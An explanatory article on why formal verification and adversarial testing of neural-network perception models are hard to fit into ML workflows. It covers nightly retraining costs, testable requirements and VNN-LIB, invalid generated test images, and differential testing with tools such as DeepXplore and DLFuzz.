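# Obstacles to using formal and adversarial testing in machine-learning development

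## The methods and the workflow they must fit

Engineers usually judge a machine-learning model by how often it gives the right answer on a set of typical examples. Formal and adversarial testing go further. In formal testing, some steps, such as generating test inputs or checking the region around a sample, follow a mathematical definition that a person or a program can verify. Adversarial testing is a search for inputs that make the model fail. The two overlap because many of these searches include formal steps. The methods come mostly from ordinary software engineering, and researchers began adapting them to neural networks in the late 2010s. Running them on every new version of a model takes computing time and engineering work.

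Christian Heinzemann, Gesina Schwalbe and Matthias Woehrle set out the main obstacles in a short passage of *Inspect, Understand, Overcome* (2021), a survey of practical safety methods for neural networks by Houben, Abrecht and colleagues. Heinzemann and Woehrle worked at Robert Bosch and Schwalbe at Continental, both car-industry suppliers. The survey grew out of a German research project on safe AI for automated driving, and its roughly three dozen contributors came largely from carmakers, suppliers and research institutes. The three wrote about perception networks, which take in camera images and pick out the road, other cars and pedestrians. In the abstract of a talk, *Testing Deep Learning-based Visual Perception for Automated Driving*, Heinzemann concluded that such networks need several diverse test sets.

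### What a neural network computes

A neural network is a function built from layers of simple units, or neurons. Each unit multiplies the numbers it receives by weights, adds up the results together with a constant (the bias), and passes the sum through a fixed activation function. The number that comes out is the unit's activation, and it goes on to the next layer. For a long time the most common activation function was the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which returns the sum if it is positive and zero otherwise:

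a = max(0, w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b)

A ReLU unit with weights 2 and −1 and a bias of −0.5 outputs 1 when its inputs are 1 and 0.5, because the weighted sum plus the bias is 1. If the first input drops to 0.2, the sum falls to −0.6 and the unit outputs 0. A ReLU is therefore either on or off, and its output follows a linear formula in each state. Some testing methods use these states by counting which units a set of tests has switched on. Some proof programs, such as Reluplex, gain much of their speed from the same two-piece structure, according to Goodfellow and Papernot in *The challenge of verification and testing of machine learning*.

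An image classifier takes pixel values as input and computes a score for each class. Its answer is the class with the highest score. One pass from pixels to scores is called an inference. Training adjusts the network's weights, which number in the millions for networks in practical use, until the answers on the training images mostly match their labels. Nobody writes down the resulting decision rule. A reviewer can read ordinary code line by line, but, as Houben and colleagues point out, people can hardly assess by hand what a single processing step in a network contributes to its behaviour. Developers therefore have to rely mostly on testing to check a network.

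### From data to deployment

Ashmore, Calinescu and Paterson (2019), in *Assuring the Machine Learning Lifecycle*, divided the work on a model into four stages. In data management, a team collects, cleans and labels data, and sets aside a verification set separate from the training set. In model learning, the team chooses a network type and trains the model. In model verification, it checks whether the trained model meets its requirements on inputs the model has not seen. If a check fails, the team returns to the data or the training. Deployment puts the model into a larger system, where somebody has to monitor and update it. Paleyes, Urma and Lawrence (2020), in *Challenges in Deploying Machine Learning*, used the same stages to sort published reports from industry, but warned that in practice the stages run partly in parallel.

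Formal and adversarial tests belong mainly to the verification stage, which Ashmore and colleagues split into three activities. Developers first turn the requirements into tests and mathematical properties. In testing, they run chosen inputs through the model and compare the outputs with the expected ones. In formal verification, they prove that a property holds or find a counterexample, a concrete input that violates it. Ashmore and colleagues added that developers often treat the verification stage lightly when the application is not critical. A year later, Paleyes and colleagues repeated the Ashmore group's observation that formal verification rarely happens in practice.

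Researchers define "verification" differently, which causes some confusion. Ashmore and colleagues use it for ordinary tests as well as proofs. Goodfellow and Papernot reserve it for a compelling argument that a system will not misbehave under a very broad range of circumstances. They distinguish this from testing, which means trying the system under several conditions and watching for defects.

Most teams use a simpler method at this stage. According to *FuzzInsight* (2026), test engineers usually run the model on a labelled test set and compute its accuracy and similar metrics. This takes one inference and one label comparison per image. However, a test that finds n inputs on which the model fails shows only that at least n such inputs exist. Goodfellow and Papernot argue that a security guarantee requires assurance that at most n exist, which no amount of sampling can give when an attacker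 is free to choose the inputs. They considered ordinary testing adequate for traditional applications, where the inputs in use resemble those in the test set.

### Why the tests have to run again

A single thorough examination before release would be expensive but manageable. However, many models are soon retrained. *Machine Learning Methods for Small Data and Upstream Bioprocessing Applications* (2025), a review, gives two main reasons for retraining. The data may change after release (concept drift), or the first training set may have been too small, so that new data improve the model even without drift.

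In the interviews for *Operationalizing Machine Learning* (2022), engineers reported retraining their models at intervals ranging from an hour to several months. One retrained every day so that performance would not suffer for longer than a day. Another, whose model took three to four hours to train, started each run when the last one finished. None of the engineers reported a scientific procedure for choosing the interval. According to *When to retrain a machine learning model* (2025), the problem of deciding when to retrain is ubiquitous in industry, but few papers address it directly.

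Frequent retraining takes computing power and engineering effort and carries operational risk, as *Multi-objective drift-aware MLOps agent for model retraining* (2026) notes. The fixed schedules and thresholds that teams commonly use can trigger it too often or too rarely. *MLOps Monitoring at Scale for Digital Platforms* (2025) describes using a monitoring system to determine when to retrain forecasting models for London boroughs. Most boroughs needed a new model about once a week, and some went several weeks without one.

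However, some production models are retrained nightly. *Look Before You Launch* (2026) describes a system that predicts how fast training jobs will run on different hardware. Every night, an automated job retrains the system's models on a moving 30-day window of roughly 750,000 job attempts, holding out the newest day to measure accuracy. When the run completes, it redirects a production pointer to the new version, so the new model goes into use without a code change. In a system like this, any further test meant to stop a bad model has to run inside the same automation and finish in time.

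Retraining also invalidates earlier test results, because the new model has new weights and a proof about the old weights does not cover them. In ordinary software only the code changes between versions, but Paleyes and colleagues count the code, the model and the data as things that change in a machine-learning system. A change in any of them is a reason to test again.

### The methods and what they cost

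Differential testing runs the same input through two or more models, or two implementations of one model, and flags disagreements. It needs no labels, because if one network classifies a picture as a bus and another classifies it as a lorry, at least one of them is wrong. It misses mistakes that all the models share. Houben and colleagues put the computation at several inferences per initial test sample, since every model has to process it.

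Data augmentation makes new inputs by transforming existing ones, for instance by rotating a photograph or changing its contrast. It is a standard training technique, and the transformed inputs can also serve as tests if the original label is still correct for them. Testing this way again requires several inferences per sample, one for each transformed copy.

A fuzzer makes small changes to existing inputs (seed inputs), runs the model on the changed inputs, keeps the ones that lead to new behaviour and changes those again. Many fuzzers decide what counts as new by using a coverage criterion, a rule that defines a list of targets in the network, such as "each unit has been on at least once". Fuzzing produces concrete counterexamples quickly but cannot certify that a model is safe, as *Tensor-Based Batch Fuzzing with Adaptive Perturbation Scaling for Deep Neural Networks* (2026) acknowledges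 about its own method.

Concolic testing, whose name combines "concrete" and "symbolic", pursues chosen targets more directly. The testing tool runs the network on a concrete input and records the run as mathematical constraints. A solver then constructs a similar input that would hit a target the tests have so far missed, and the tool runs the network on that input next.

Houben and colleagues note that fuzzing and concolic testing need much more computation than a few extra inferences, because both apply an optimisation to each given sample. In practice, this is a search of many steps with no guarantee of convergence, so it may never reach the team's coverage goal. Methods that work in rounds also need tight integration into the testing workflow. An ordinary accuracy test reads a fixed file of images and can run almost anywhere, but in fuzzing the outcome of one round determines the inputs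 of the next, and a fuzzer that measures coverage inside the network needs access to its activations as well as its outputs. The team also has to choose coverage criteria and seed inputs under limited resources, and *FuzzInsight* still describes this choice in 2026 as an under-specified problem for practitioners.

A proof covers every input in a region instead of checking a single test input. A program called a verifier takes the trained network, the region and a property, and attempts the proof. The property is often local robustness, which means that the network's answer stays the same for every image within a stated distance of a given one. Proof methods usually have to trade computing time against the precision or completeness of the result.

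Another obstacle to all of these methods is that people tend to use machine learning for tasks they cannot specify formally, so it is hard to write down what a test should check. Faster hardware does not remove this obstacle.

The passage describes existing formal methods as "quite costly to integrate into testing workflows" and cites *Open Questions in Testing of Learned Computer Vision Functions for Automated Driving* (Woehrle, Gladisch and Heinzemann, 2019), a workshop paper from the SAFECOMP safety conference. Woehrle and Heinzemann co-wrote both, so the citation shows where the judgement came from but adds no independent support. The passage is a list by engineers who knew the problem at first hand, but it gives no timings, so a reader cannot tell whether "costly" means a few more minutes or a few more weeks.

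The passage's case for local checks over proofs about all possible inputs comes from the same 2019 paper. Most arrangements of pixel values look like static, and nobody expects a safety property to hold for them. Real images make up a far smaller part of the input space, and nobody knows its exact boundaries. Houben and colleagues therefore consider it more practical to start from valid images and test inputs close to them.

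### A running example

To estimate the computing time these methods need, suppose that a team maintains an image classifier and retrains it every night. It has 10,000 labelled test images and one GPU, the type of processor on which such networks usually run. The classifier processes images one at a time, and each inference takes 5 milliseconds. After training, the team has 8 hours to test the new model before it must decide whether to release it. Because the team trained the network itself, it has white-box access, meaning it can read the weights and internal activations as well as the outputs.

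The ordinary accuracy test needs one inference per image:

10,000 × 0.005 seconds = 50 seconds

That is less than 0.2 percent of the window. The full 8 hours are 28,800 seconds, enough for 5.76 million inferences, or 576 for each test image. A method that treats every image separately has 2.88 seconds of GPU time per image. Real figures would vary with the hardware, and a team that processes images in batches could run more inferences in the same night.

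## Writing testable requirements and keeping test inputs valid

Every test needs a test oracle, which is a way to decide whether the model's output is right. The difficulty of finding one is called the oracle problem. For the 10,000 labelled images in the running example, the label is the oracle. A newly generated image has no label, so the team needs a rule that supplies the expected answer.

### Why a full specification is rare

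Programmers can often write such a rule for ordinary software. For example, squaring the output of a square-root function must give back the input. The function should also reject negative numbers. *When and Why Test Generators for Deep Learning Produce Invalid Inputs* (Riccio and Tonella, 2022) contrasts this with a network trained on pictures of animals. The network accepts any array of numbers of the right size, so when given a picture of a car, it returns the name of an animal instead of raising an error.

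Nobody has a formula for "this image contains a pedestrian". An image of a pedestrian half hidden behind a van and one of a pedestrian pushing a pram in the dark have almost no pixel values in common. Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues (2025) point out in *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* that people usually turn to machine learning when they have examples of inputs and outputs but no general algorithm. A formula precise enough to check every answer would nearly be that algorithm.

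*Engineering problems in machine learning systems* (Kuwajima, Yasuoka and Nakae, 2019) proposes using the test data as the requirement, with the developer and the customer agreeing on its make-up at the start. Teams usually take the test set from images they have already collected, so it reflects whatever they happened to collect. In the paper's example, 40 percent of the test images show fine days, 30 percent fine nights, 20 percent rainy days and 10 percent rainy nights. The model must recognise 90 percent of pedestrians and 80 percent of vehicles by day, and 85 percent of each at night.

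A team can check these targets by counting, but they are averages over labelled images, so they can't show whether the output for a single new image is correct. A complete list of conditions would also be very long. CV-HAZOP, a catalogue of hazards for computer vision, had 1,469 entries when Kuwajima and colleagues wrote their paper, and the number of combinations to test grows much faster than the number of entries.

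### Partial requirements

Testers therefore write rules that cover only part of what they want from the model. The most common one is local robustness, which Cordeiro and colleagues define as follows. A network f is robust around an input x̂ if, for all inputs x,

‖x̂ − x‖ ≤ ε ⟹ ‖f(x̂) − f(x)‖ ≤ δ

The double bars stand for a distance, and ε and δ are small constants that the tester chooses. Any input within ε of the original must produce an output within δ of the original output. For images, testers often measure the distance as the largest change to any pixel value. If pixel values run from 0 to 1 and ε is 0.01, every pixel may become lighter or darker by up to 0.01. For a classifier, the output condition is usually that the highest-scoring class stays the same.

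The formula compares the network's answers only with each other, so a network can satisfy it even when its original answer is wrong. For example, a network that labels every image "bus" would count as perfectly robust. Testers can avoid this problem by starting from a correctly classified image, or by requiring the known label instead of the network's answer. If ε is too large, the region may also contain images that belong to another class.

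A metamorphic relation is a rule for how the output should change, or stay the same, when the input changes in a known way:

f(T(x)) = g(f(x))

T is the change to the input and g is the expected change to the output. If T rotates a photograph of a bus by three degrees, g leaves the class unchanged. If T mirrors a road scene for a steering network, g turns a left steering angle into an equal right one. Rotating a photograph can change nearly every pixel by far more than 0.01, so metamorphic relations can test inputs that a small ε excludes. However, they check only consistency, and each one depends on someone's judgement that T does not alter what the picture shows.

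In some applications, engineers can write rules about the task itself. ACAS Xu is a collision-avoidance system for aircraft, and its neural-network version is the oldest benchmark in neural-network verification. The network takes five measurements, covering the distance to an intruding aircraft, the angles and the speeds, and returns one of five advisories, such as "strong left" or "clear of conflict". The engineers who designed the software wrote nine properties for it. Property 3 is a safety requirement that the network never advise "clear of conflict" when the intruder is directly ahead and moving towards the aircraft. Engineers can express it as intervals on the five inputs and one condition on the output. They cannot write such a rule for a perception network, because no interval on a pixel value corresponds to "directly ahead".

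Cordeiro and colleagues also list requirements that involve two networks or all possible inputs. Local equivalence requires two networks to give similar outputs for each input near a chosen one. A team that retrains its model every night could use it to check that the new model closely matches the old one around important images. Global robustness extends the robustness condition to every input. This is too strict for a classifier, because two almost identical images can fall on either side of the boundary between "bus" and "lorry". A newer version, confidence-based robustness, allows the answer to change near such a boundary.

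### Writing the requirement for a tool

A verifier needs a formal requirement, which usually consists of a condition P on the network's inputs and a condition Q on its outputs. The verifier has to show that every input satisfying P produces an output satisfying Q. Most teams write the two conditions in VNN-LIB, the field's standard query language, and supply the network in a separate ONNX file.

VNN-LIB can express only searches for an input that meets a list of conditions, so the writer has to negate the requirement by hand. Suppose an image shows a 7 and the network should give 7 the highest score for every image in a region. The query has to describe an image in the region for which at least one other digit scores at least as high as 7. Such an image is a counterexample, and the requirement holds if the solver proves that none exists. A writer who puts "all other digits" instead of "at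 least one" has described an image for which 7 scores lowest. The solver would probably find none, and the team would mistake the result for a proof of robustness.

Errors like this are hard to spot because the files are so long. The first version of VNN-LIB had no variable for a whole image, so the writer had to bound every pixel separately. Cordeiro and colleagues report that the one-line robustness formula grows to a couple of thousand lines for a network with 792 inputs and ten classes. Two bounds per input account for 1,584 of the conditions. A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 input values and needs 301,056 bounds. Each of the 10,000 test images in the running example would need its own set. A script can write these files, but nobody will review them.

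The format also describes only one network at a time, so it can't be used to directly compare two versions of a model, such as last night's and tonight's. It lacks a precise grammar too. *VNN-LIB 2.0* (Roy, Antony and colleagues, 2026) reports that different solvers ended up with incompatible variants of the language.

A requirement is meant to apply only to realistic inputs, but this set is enormous. In *Statistical Challenges with Dataset Construction*, Goldman and Tsotsos (2024) give a very conservative estimate that a camera could capture at least 10^400 of the more than 10^6,000,000 possible colour images of 1,200 by 1,200 pixels. Verification teams usually check small regions around the training images instead, but VNN-LIB cannot refer to a dataset, so a separate script has to produce these regions.

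### The embedding gap

Engineers state requirements in metres, speeds and switch positions, but a network receives a list of numbers that other code has already scaled or encoded. Cordeiro and colleagues call this mismatch the embedding gap. Their example is an input with two possible values, "Yes" and "No", encoded as 0 and 1. The exact condition is "x = 0 or x = 1", but every "or" greatly increases the computation needed for verification. Most people write 0 ≤ x ≤ 1 instead, which also admits meaningless values such as 0.97. A proof over the whole interval still covers both real values, but the verifier may report a counterexample at 0.97 that could never occur.

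Errors in scaling are more serious. Someone has to convert "directly ahead" into the network's units. If a colleague later changes the scaling code, the old numbers will describe a different set of situations, and the verifier will still return an answer, but for the wrong region.

To close the gap, Cordeiro and colleagues split the proof into three parts. In the first, the verifier proves a property of the network alone. The second shows that any network with this property behaves correctly once the encoding and decoding steps are added. The third shows that the whole program is safe with any component that behaves this way.

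Two newer languages, CAISAR and Vehicle, take over part of this work. CAISAR builds on WhyML, a language for program verification. Its users can write one requirement about several networks, load a dataset from a file and send the result to many solvers. Vehicle lets its users write "for all" directly and checks before verification that the array sizes match. In a few dozen lines, a user can define a valid image as a 28 by 28 grid of values between 0 and 1, state once what robustness means, and apply the definition to every image in a dataset. Users can also describe the encoding and decoding steps, and in the comparison by Cordeiro and colleagues, Vehicle is the only existing tool that addresses the embedding gap. Vehicle works with far fewer solvers than CAISAR. Developers of both languages helped write the paper, which describes the languages as prototypes and doesn't measure how much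 time they save.

The VNN-LIB format has also changed. Matthew Daggitt, a co-author of both papers on the language, announced version 2.0 on vnn-list, the field's mailing list, on 14 December 2025. Roy and colleagues describe the new version as having an exact grammar and mathematical meaning, and they used Agda, a program for machine-checked proofs, to check them for consistency. A query can now cover several networks, networks with several inputs and outputs, and values inside a network. The writer can also declare that two networks share a structure but have different weights, as happens after retraining. Solvers can then reuse results from one network when they analyse the other.

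Version 2.0 also requires the writer to choose a number type. Computers run networks with rounded numbers, but many solvers assume exact numbers, so a proof may not hold for the network in use. A writer who declares the type "real" permits exact arithmetic and accepts this risk. Bounds still apply to one array element at a time, and the writer still has to negate the requirement by hand. The new query format also contains no reference to a dataset, so teams still need scripts or a language such as CAISAR or Vehicle on top of it. Roy and colleagues report that the teams behind several leading solvers had committed to supporting version 2.0.

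### When a generated image is not a fair test

A well-written requirement can still produce false failures if the test inputs are invalid or mislabeled. Riccio and Tonella define a valid input as one that a human can confidently label within the task's domain. An almost white image is invalid by this definition. Other images are valid but no longer match their original label. If a tool alters an image of a 5 until everyone reads it as a 6, it will record a failure when a network correctly classifies the image as a 6.

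An image can also be recognisable and correctly labelled but unlikely to occur in use. Tools that add carefully chosen pixel noise produce many such images. Riccio and Tonella consider them more relevant to security, where an attacker might make them, than to ordinary functional testing. Houben and colleagues write that training on such images can help a model even if they would never appear in deployment.

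Riccio and Tonella ran five test generators on three image classifiers to find out how often the generators produce invalid images. DeepXplore and DLFuzz change pixels directly. Sinvad and Feature Perturbations use a generative network, which has learned to produce images resembling its training data. DeepJanus turns a digit into a line drawing, changes the lines and converts the result back into pixels. Each tool produced 100 images for MNIST (handwritten digits) and 100 for SVHN (digits from house numbers), and four of the tools also produced 20 images each for ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. Every image started as a "5" or a "pizza", and the classifier gave the finished image a label other than the original.

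The 220 assessors came from Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. Two assessors judged each image, and Riccio and Tonella discarded the images on which the assessors disagreed. In the table, the first figure in each cell is the percentage of images that the assessors judged valid. The second is the percentage of those valid images that kept their original label.

| Generator | MNIST | SVHN | ImageNet |
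|---|---|---|---|
| DeepXplore | 81 / 92 | 77 / 79 | 90 / 94 |
| DLFuzz | 100 / 99 | 96 / 50 | 100 / 95 |
| Sinvad | 100 / 58 | 90 / 9 | 60 / 83 |
| Feature Perturbations | 99 / 54 | 81 / 46 | 100 / 100 |
| DeepJanus | 100 / 93 | 61 / 9 | not run |

Most images were recognisable, but many no longer matched their original label. On house numbers, the five tools preserved the label in only 38 percent of valid images on average. Sinvad's house-number images were 90 percent valid, but only 9 percent of those still showed a 5, so only about 8 in 100 of its reported failures were real classifier errors. A developer who trusted the tool would have spent most of their time on false alarms.

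The exact percentages may not carry over to other tasks. Riccio and Tonella used one starting class per dataset, and the ImageNet figures are based on only 20 images per tool. The ImageNet assessors also chose from four options, including the expected class and the classifier's answer, which may have made doubtful images easier to name. The wide gap between the share of images that were recognisable and the share that had the right label is less likely to be due to chance, since it appears for several tools on both digit datasets.

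Newer generators make more convincing pictures. *DILLEMA* (2025) describes a tool that alters photographs using a language model and a diffusion model, which generates images by gradually removing noise. In a random sample of 300 altered images, human judges found only one that no longer matched its label. However, they accepted just 82.7 percent of the images that the classifier got wrong. Bad images are more common among failures because a picture that no longer matches its label is very likely to count as a failure. Riccio and Tonella cite an earlier study of their own in which images that caused failures were more often invalid when the model under test was a good one. Testers should therefore expect a larger share of false alarms as a model improves.

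The judges in the *DILLEMA* study also checked driving scenes. The alterations preserved the road in 98.9 percent of cases and vehicles in all of them, but pedestrians in only 84.6 percent. The pedestrian figure reflects two losses in 13 usable answers, which is too small a sample for a reliable rate. Still, anyone building a test set for a driving system needs to notice when an alteration removes pedestrians.

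*Latent Regularization in Generative Test Input Generation* (2026) describes a way to produce fewer invalid test inputs by keeping a generative network closer to the typical images it has learned. Without this restriction, two assessors accepted 11 of 25 handwritten digits, and the tool used 42 starting points for every accepted image. At the best setting, they accepted 80 percent. In *HyperNet-Adaptation for Diffusion-Based Test Case Generation*, Weissl, Riccio and colleagues (2026) report that, in the best case, people rated their tool's images 90 percent more realistic than those of earlier generators, though a realistic image may still show the wrong thing.

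When a tool generates test images from written requirements, the oracle problem applies to the images as well as the outputs. *RBT4DNN* (2025) explains that its developers had no exact specification of a correct image, so several of them independently judged random samples. Outside assessors would have been more convincing, because the developers knew what each image was supposed to show.

### Replacing the human judge

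Checking thousands of images by hand is slow, so researchers have tried to automate it. According to the survey *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* (2025), some studies measure the average distance between the original and generated images. A small distance makes a changed label less likely but does not rule it out, and the measure would reject a harmless rotation.

Riccio and Tonella compared the judgments of two filters, DAIV and SelfOracle, with those of their human assessors. Both filters use a network that learns to compress training images into a few numbers and rebuild them. The network rebuilds unfamiliar images badly, so the filter rejects any image whose rebuilt version matches the original too poorly. DAIV sets the cut-off using a second dataset of deliberately unsuitable images, while SelfOracle sets it from the share of normal images the user is willing to reject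 by mistake.

The filters agreed with people 78 percent of the time, which Riccio and Tonella call a good match, but their detailed counts are less encouraging. Across MNIST and ImageNet, both assessors judged 25 images invalid, and each filter accepted all 25. The filters accepted every ImageNet image, so their 87 percent accuracy there is the same as it would have been with no filter. On MNIST, DAIV rejected most of the valid DeepXplore and DLFuzz images, apparently because their backgrounds were no longer completely black. The filters rejected invalid house numbers from DeepJanus, but they also rejected nearly all its valid ones. Neither filter checks whether the label has changed, which was the more common fault in this study.

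*Test Input Validation for Vision-based DL Systems* (Ghobari, Amini and colleagues, 2025) describes HiL-TV, a tool that checks altered test images with human help. The project's industrial partner, SmartInside AI, looks for faults in power-grid equipment and adds artificial snow to photographs from South Korea to test its software for Canadian winters. Some of the altered images are useless, for example when the snow hides the equipment. HiL-TV compares each altered image with its original on 13 measures, such as texture and structure, and a small classifier then decides whether the alteration is acceptable. When its confidence is low, a person decides, and the classifier learns from the answer.

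HiL-TV reached an average accuracy of 97 percent on the power-grid images and a public dataset. With the same amount of manual work, it beat two earlier filters that each relied on a single measure. Using several measures raised accuracy by 4.6 percent over one of these filters and by 15 percent over the other, and the human answers added another 7.5 percent. The method saves less labour than the word "automated" suggests, because people had already labelled 25, 50 or 75 percent of each dataset for the comparison.

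Riccio and Tonella's procedure requires 2,000 judgements per thousand images, and they do not report what they paid for them. If each judgement takes five seconds, a thousand images need about 2.8 hours of human work. The team in the running example tests its models at night, when nobody may be available to judge the images. The team could have people review only the images that the model got wrong, but they would have to do this before the release decision.

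The team can also reuse its checks. Whether a picture shows a bus does not depend on the network's weights, so an image that people have approved remains a valid test for every later model. A metamorphic relation can also be reused once people have agreed how far a photograph may be rotated or darkened. Tools that search for one model's weak points save less work, because they produce new images after every retraining and people have to check those too.

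## Comparing models and transforming test data

To avoid labelling new test images by hand, a team can run each image through several models and look for disagreements, or transform images that already have labels. Both methods can work with only extra inferences, though some tools add a search.

### How DeepXplore works

DeepXplore, which Pei, Cao and colleagues (2017), in *DeepXplore*, introduced, does more than compare models on existing images. It changes the images until the models disagree. The user supplies at least two trained networks for the same task and a set of unlabelled seed images. The tool takes a seed that all the networks assign to the same class, c, and picks one network, j, at random. It then alters the image x to increase this quantity:

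Σ Fₖ(x)[c] − λ₁ Fⱼ(x)[c] + λ₂ fₙ(x)

Fₖ(x)[c] is the score that network k gives to class c, and the sum covers every network except j. The quantity grows when the other networks still give class c a high score and network j no longer does. The last term, fₙ(x), is the activation of a unit that no test has yet pushed above a chosen threshold. Including it raises neuron coverage, the share of units that at least one test has pushed above that threshold. The constants λ₁ and λ₂ set the relative weights of the terms.

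Suppose three networks each give "bus" a score of 0.9. With λ₁ = 1, the first two terms add up to 0.9 + 0.9 − 0.9 = 0.9. If darkening the image lowers network j's score to 0.3 but the other two only to 0.8, the sum rises to 0.8 + 0.8 − 0.3 = 1.3. The search therefore makes the image darker.

To find such a direction, DeepXplore computes the gradient, which measures how the quantity responds to a small change in each pixel. It adds a multiple of the gradient to the image and repeats the calculation, a procedure called gradient ascent. Training uses similar calculations to adjust a network's weights, whereas DeepXplore leaves the weights fixed and changes the image. It needs white-box access to every network to compute these gradients.

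An unrestricted search could change each pixel separately and produce noise, so Pei and colleagues allowed only three kinds of change to images: making the whole picture lighter or darker, covering one rectangle, or adding small black patches that resemble dirt on a lens. When the networks disagree, the tool saves the image, updates its record of activated units and moves on to the next seed. It stops when it reaches the coverage goal.

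Pei and colleagues tested 15 networks, three for each of five datasets. The tasks were recognising digits, classifying photographs, steering a car, and detecting malicious PDF files and Android apps. For each network, the tool started from 2,000 seeds and found between 789 and 2,000 inputs that caused a disagreement. On a laptop with a GPU, it took less than a second per input on average. One driving network correctly steered left on the original image but steered right, into a guardrail, on a slightly darker copy.

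These counts overstate the number of separate faults. Pei and colleagues warn that tiny changes to one failing image can produce many more failures with the same cause. In three runs on digits, adding the coverage term made the images more varied but reduced the number of disagreements by 10 to 14 percent. Some of the images were probably also unfair tests, since Riccio and Tonella's assessors found changed labels.

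A disagreement also does not show which network is wrong. When Pei and colleagues wanted labels for the new images, they used a majority vote. This method requires at least three networks, and it gives the wrong label whenever most of them make the same mistake.

### Finding a second model

In the running example, comparing the nightly classifier with two further models on the existing test images adds very little computing time:

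10,000 × 2 × 0.005 seconds = 100 seconds

However, someone has to train those two models. Pei and colleagues report that training VGG-16, a large image classifier, can take seven days on one GPU. The prediction and gradient calculations for one image take about 120 milliseconds on the same GPU, so it could process about 5 million images in those seven days. Pei and colleagues cite this gap as a reason their method suits large, already-trained networks. A team with only one network of this size could need another seven days of GPU time to train a second.

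Pei and colleagues expected that different networks for the same task would be easy to find, because developers often train their own. In *DLFuzz*, Guo, Jiang and colleagues (2018) considered the difficulty of finding them a main weakness of the method. The DeepXplore experiments give this view some support. The three photograph classifiers were public, but Pei and colleagues had to train all nine networks for driving, PDF files and Android apps. A company with its own classes and private images is unlikely to find a ready-made network that gives the same set of answers.

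The team in the running example could train two reference models once and keep them for several months, which would spread the work of training them over that period. As the data changed, though, the old models' outputs would differ from the nightly model's more and more often in cases where the nightly model was right.

DLFuzz needs only one model because it compares a network's answer on an original image with its answer on a slightly altered copy. It uses gradients to choose alterations that raise the scores of the four next-highest-scoring classes, lower the score of the original class and activate selected units. It keeps altered images that increase neuron coverage and stay close to the original, and alters them again.

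Guo and colleagues compared DLFuzz with DeepXplore on six image classifiers, using 20 starting images for each. On average, DLFuzz produced more than four times as many failures as DeepXplore and took 20 percent less time per failure. On ResNet50, however, DLFuzz was slower, taking 16.7 seconds per failure against DeepXplore's 10.5, because choosing among that network's roughly 94,000 units took longer.

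DLFuzz tests local robustness by comparing a model's answers on an original image and an altered one, so it misses errors where the model gives the same wrong answer to both. A second model might expose such errors by disagreeing. The test also assumes that the alteration does not change the image's correct label. Guo and colleagues checked all 366 of their failing images and found no changed labels, but Riccio and Tonella's assessors found many among the house-number images DLFuzz generated.

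### Errors that models share

The value of differential testing depends on how much the models' errors overlap. Suppose models A and B each misclassify 500 of the 10,000 test images. If their errors are independent, B will be wrong on about 25 of the images that A gets wrong, and comparing the models will expose at least 475 of A's errors. If B makes the same mistake as A on 300 images, the comparison will expose only 200. On unlabelled images, the team cannot tell how many errors the models share, because the models agree both when they make the same mistake and when they are both correct.

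*Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help to Test for Super-Human Automated Driving Performance?* (2022) reports that networks trained on the same vision task make highly correlated errors, even when their developers keep the training data and other design choices independent. Using different types of sensor somewhat reduces the correlation. A plausible explanation is that some scenes, such as a pedestrian half hidden behind a van, are hard for any network that uses only camera images.

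The three driving networks in the DeepXplore experiments were less independent than that, because they were variants of one design and Pei and colleagues trained them on the same recordings. All three could have learned the same wrong response from a mistake in those recordings, and the tool could not have detected it. The thousands of disagreements it found therefore prove that the networks have faults, but they can't be used to estimate how many faults the networks share.

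A team that trains reference models for testing should make them as different from the main model as its resources allow. Even then, agreement among the models is weak evidence that an answer is correct.

### When a second version already exists

Many teams already have a second version of their model, perhaps because they compressed it to run on a phone, kept the previous release, or trained it in one software library and deployed it in another. Comparing the two versions can show whether the compression, retraining or conversion changed the model's behaviour. TensorFuzz, for example, has searched for inputs on which a compressed network and its original disagree. Comparison cannot establish that either version is right, because the two probably share most of their errors.

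When the second version is a new release, some disagreements are improvements. Suppose tonight's model corrects 80 of last night's errors and introduces 60 new ones. Its accuracy on the 10,000 test images rises by only 0.2 percentage points, although at least 140 answers have changed. The team can use the labels to find the 60 new errors, which it may want to inspect before release. On unlabelled images, a person has to judge each change. Comparing versions on a fixed test set takes little extra computation if the team saves last night's answers, but proving that they agree on every input in a region takes far more.

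New disagreements become harder to find as the versions become more alike. Pei and colleagues measured this with a small digit classifier and modified copies of it. When the numbers of training images differed by 10,000, DeepXplore took an average of 257 steps to find a disagreement. With a difference of 100 images, the average was 616 steps. With a difference of one image, the search found no disagreement within its limit of 1,000 steps.

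If a gradient step takes three times as long as an inference, one step on two models would take roughly 30 milliseconds in the running example's nightly comparison. The 2.88 seconds available per image allow 96 steps. At 257 steps per image, the team could search from only about 3,700 of its 10,000 images in a night. The step counts come from a tiny network and may not carry over to a larger one, but a team that retrains on nearly the same data every night should expect a slow search.

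### Rounding differences and false alarms

Two implementations of the same network rarely produce identical numbers, even with identical weights. Computers round after each step of a calculation, so the order of the steps can change the result. With three significant digits, 1,000 + 4 rounds to 1,000, and adding another 4 gives 1,000 again. Adding the two 4s first gives 8, and 1,000 + 8 rounds to 1,010. Different processors and libraries may add numbers in different orders.

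Testers therefore set a numerical tolerance and ignore smaller differences. A tight tolerance produces false alarms from rounding, while a loose one hides real faults. Comparing only the predicted class removes most false alarms, but rounding can still change the class when two scores are almost equal. This comparison also misses faults that shift the scores without changing the predicted class.

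In tests of deep-learning libraries, it is hard to tell a fault from rounding. *Testing Deep Learning Libraries via Neurosymbolic Constraint Learning* (Naziri, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes Centaur, a tool for testing PyTorch and TensorFlow, two widely used libraries for building neural networks. It runs individual library functions on a CPU and a GPU, then reports crashes and differences between the outputs.

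Many inputs are illegal for a given function, such as two arrays whose sizes do not match, and the function should respond with an error message. To avoid mistaking these errors for bugs, Centaur uses a language model to propose rules for legal inputs and checks the rules against working examples. A solver then generates inputs that satisfy them. About 98 percent of Centaur's PyTorch inputs were legal, compared with 43 percent for TitanFuzz, an earlier tool.

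Naziri and colleagues still reviewed the tool's findings by hand before reporting any. They submitted 26 bug reports, and by the time they wrote the paper, developers had confirmed 18 and rejected four. One rejected report concerned a difference of about 1.07 billion between the CPU and GPU outputs. PyTorch's developers attributed it to expected floating-point differences between numerical libraries, but Naziri and colleagues maintain that it was not a false alarm. A difference of that size can be small relative to very large outputs, so developers could not settle such a dispute with an absolute tolerance alone.

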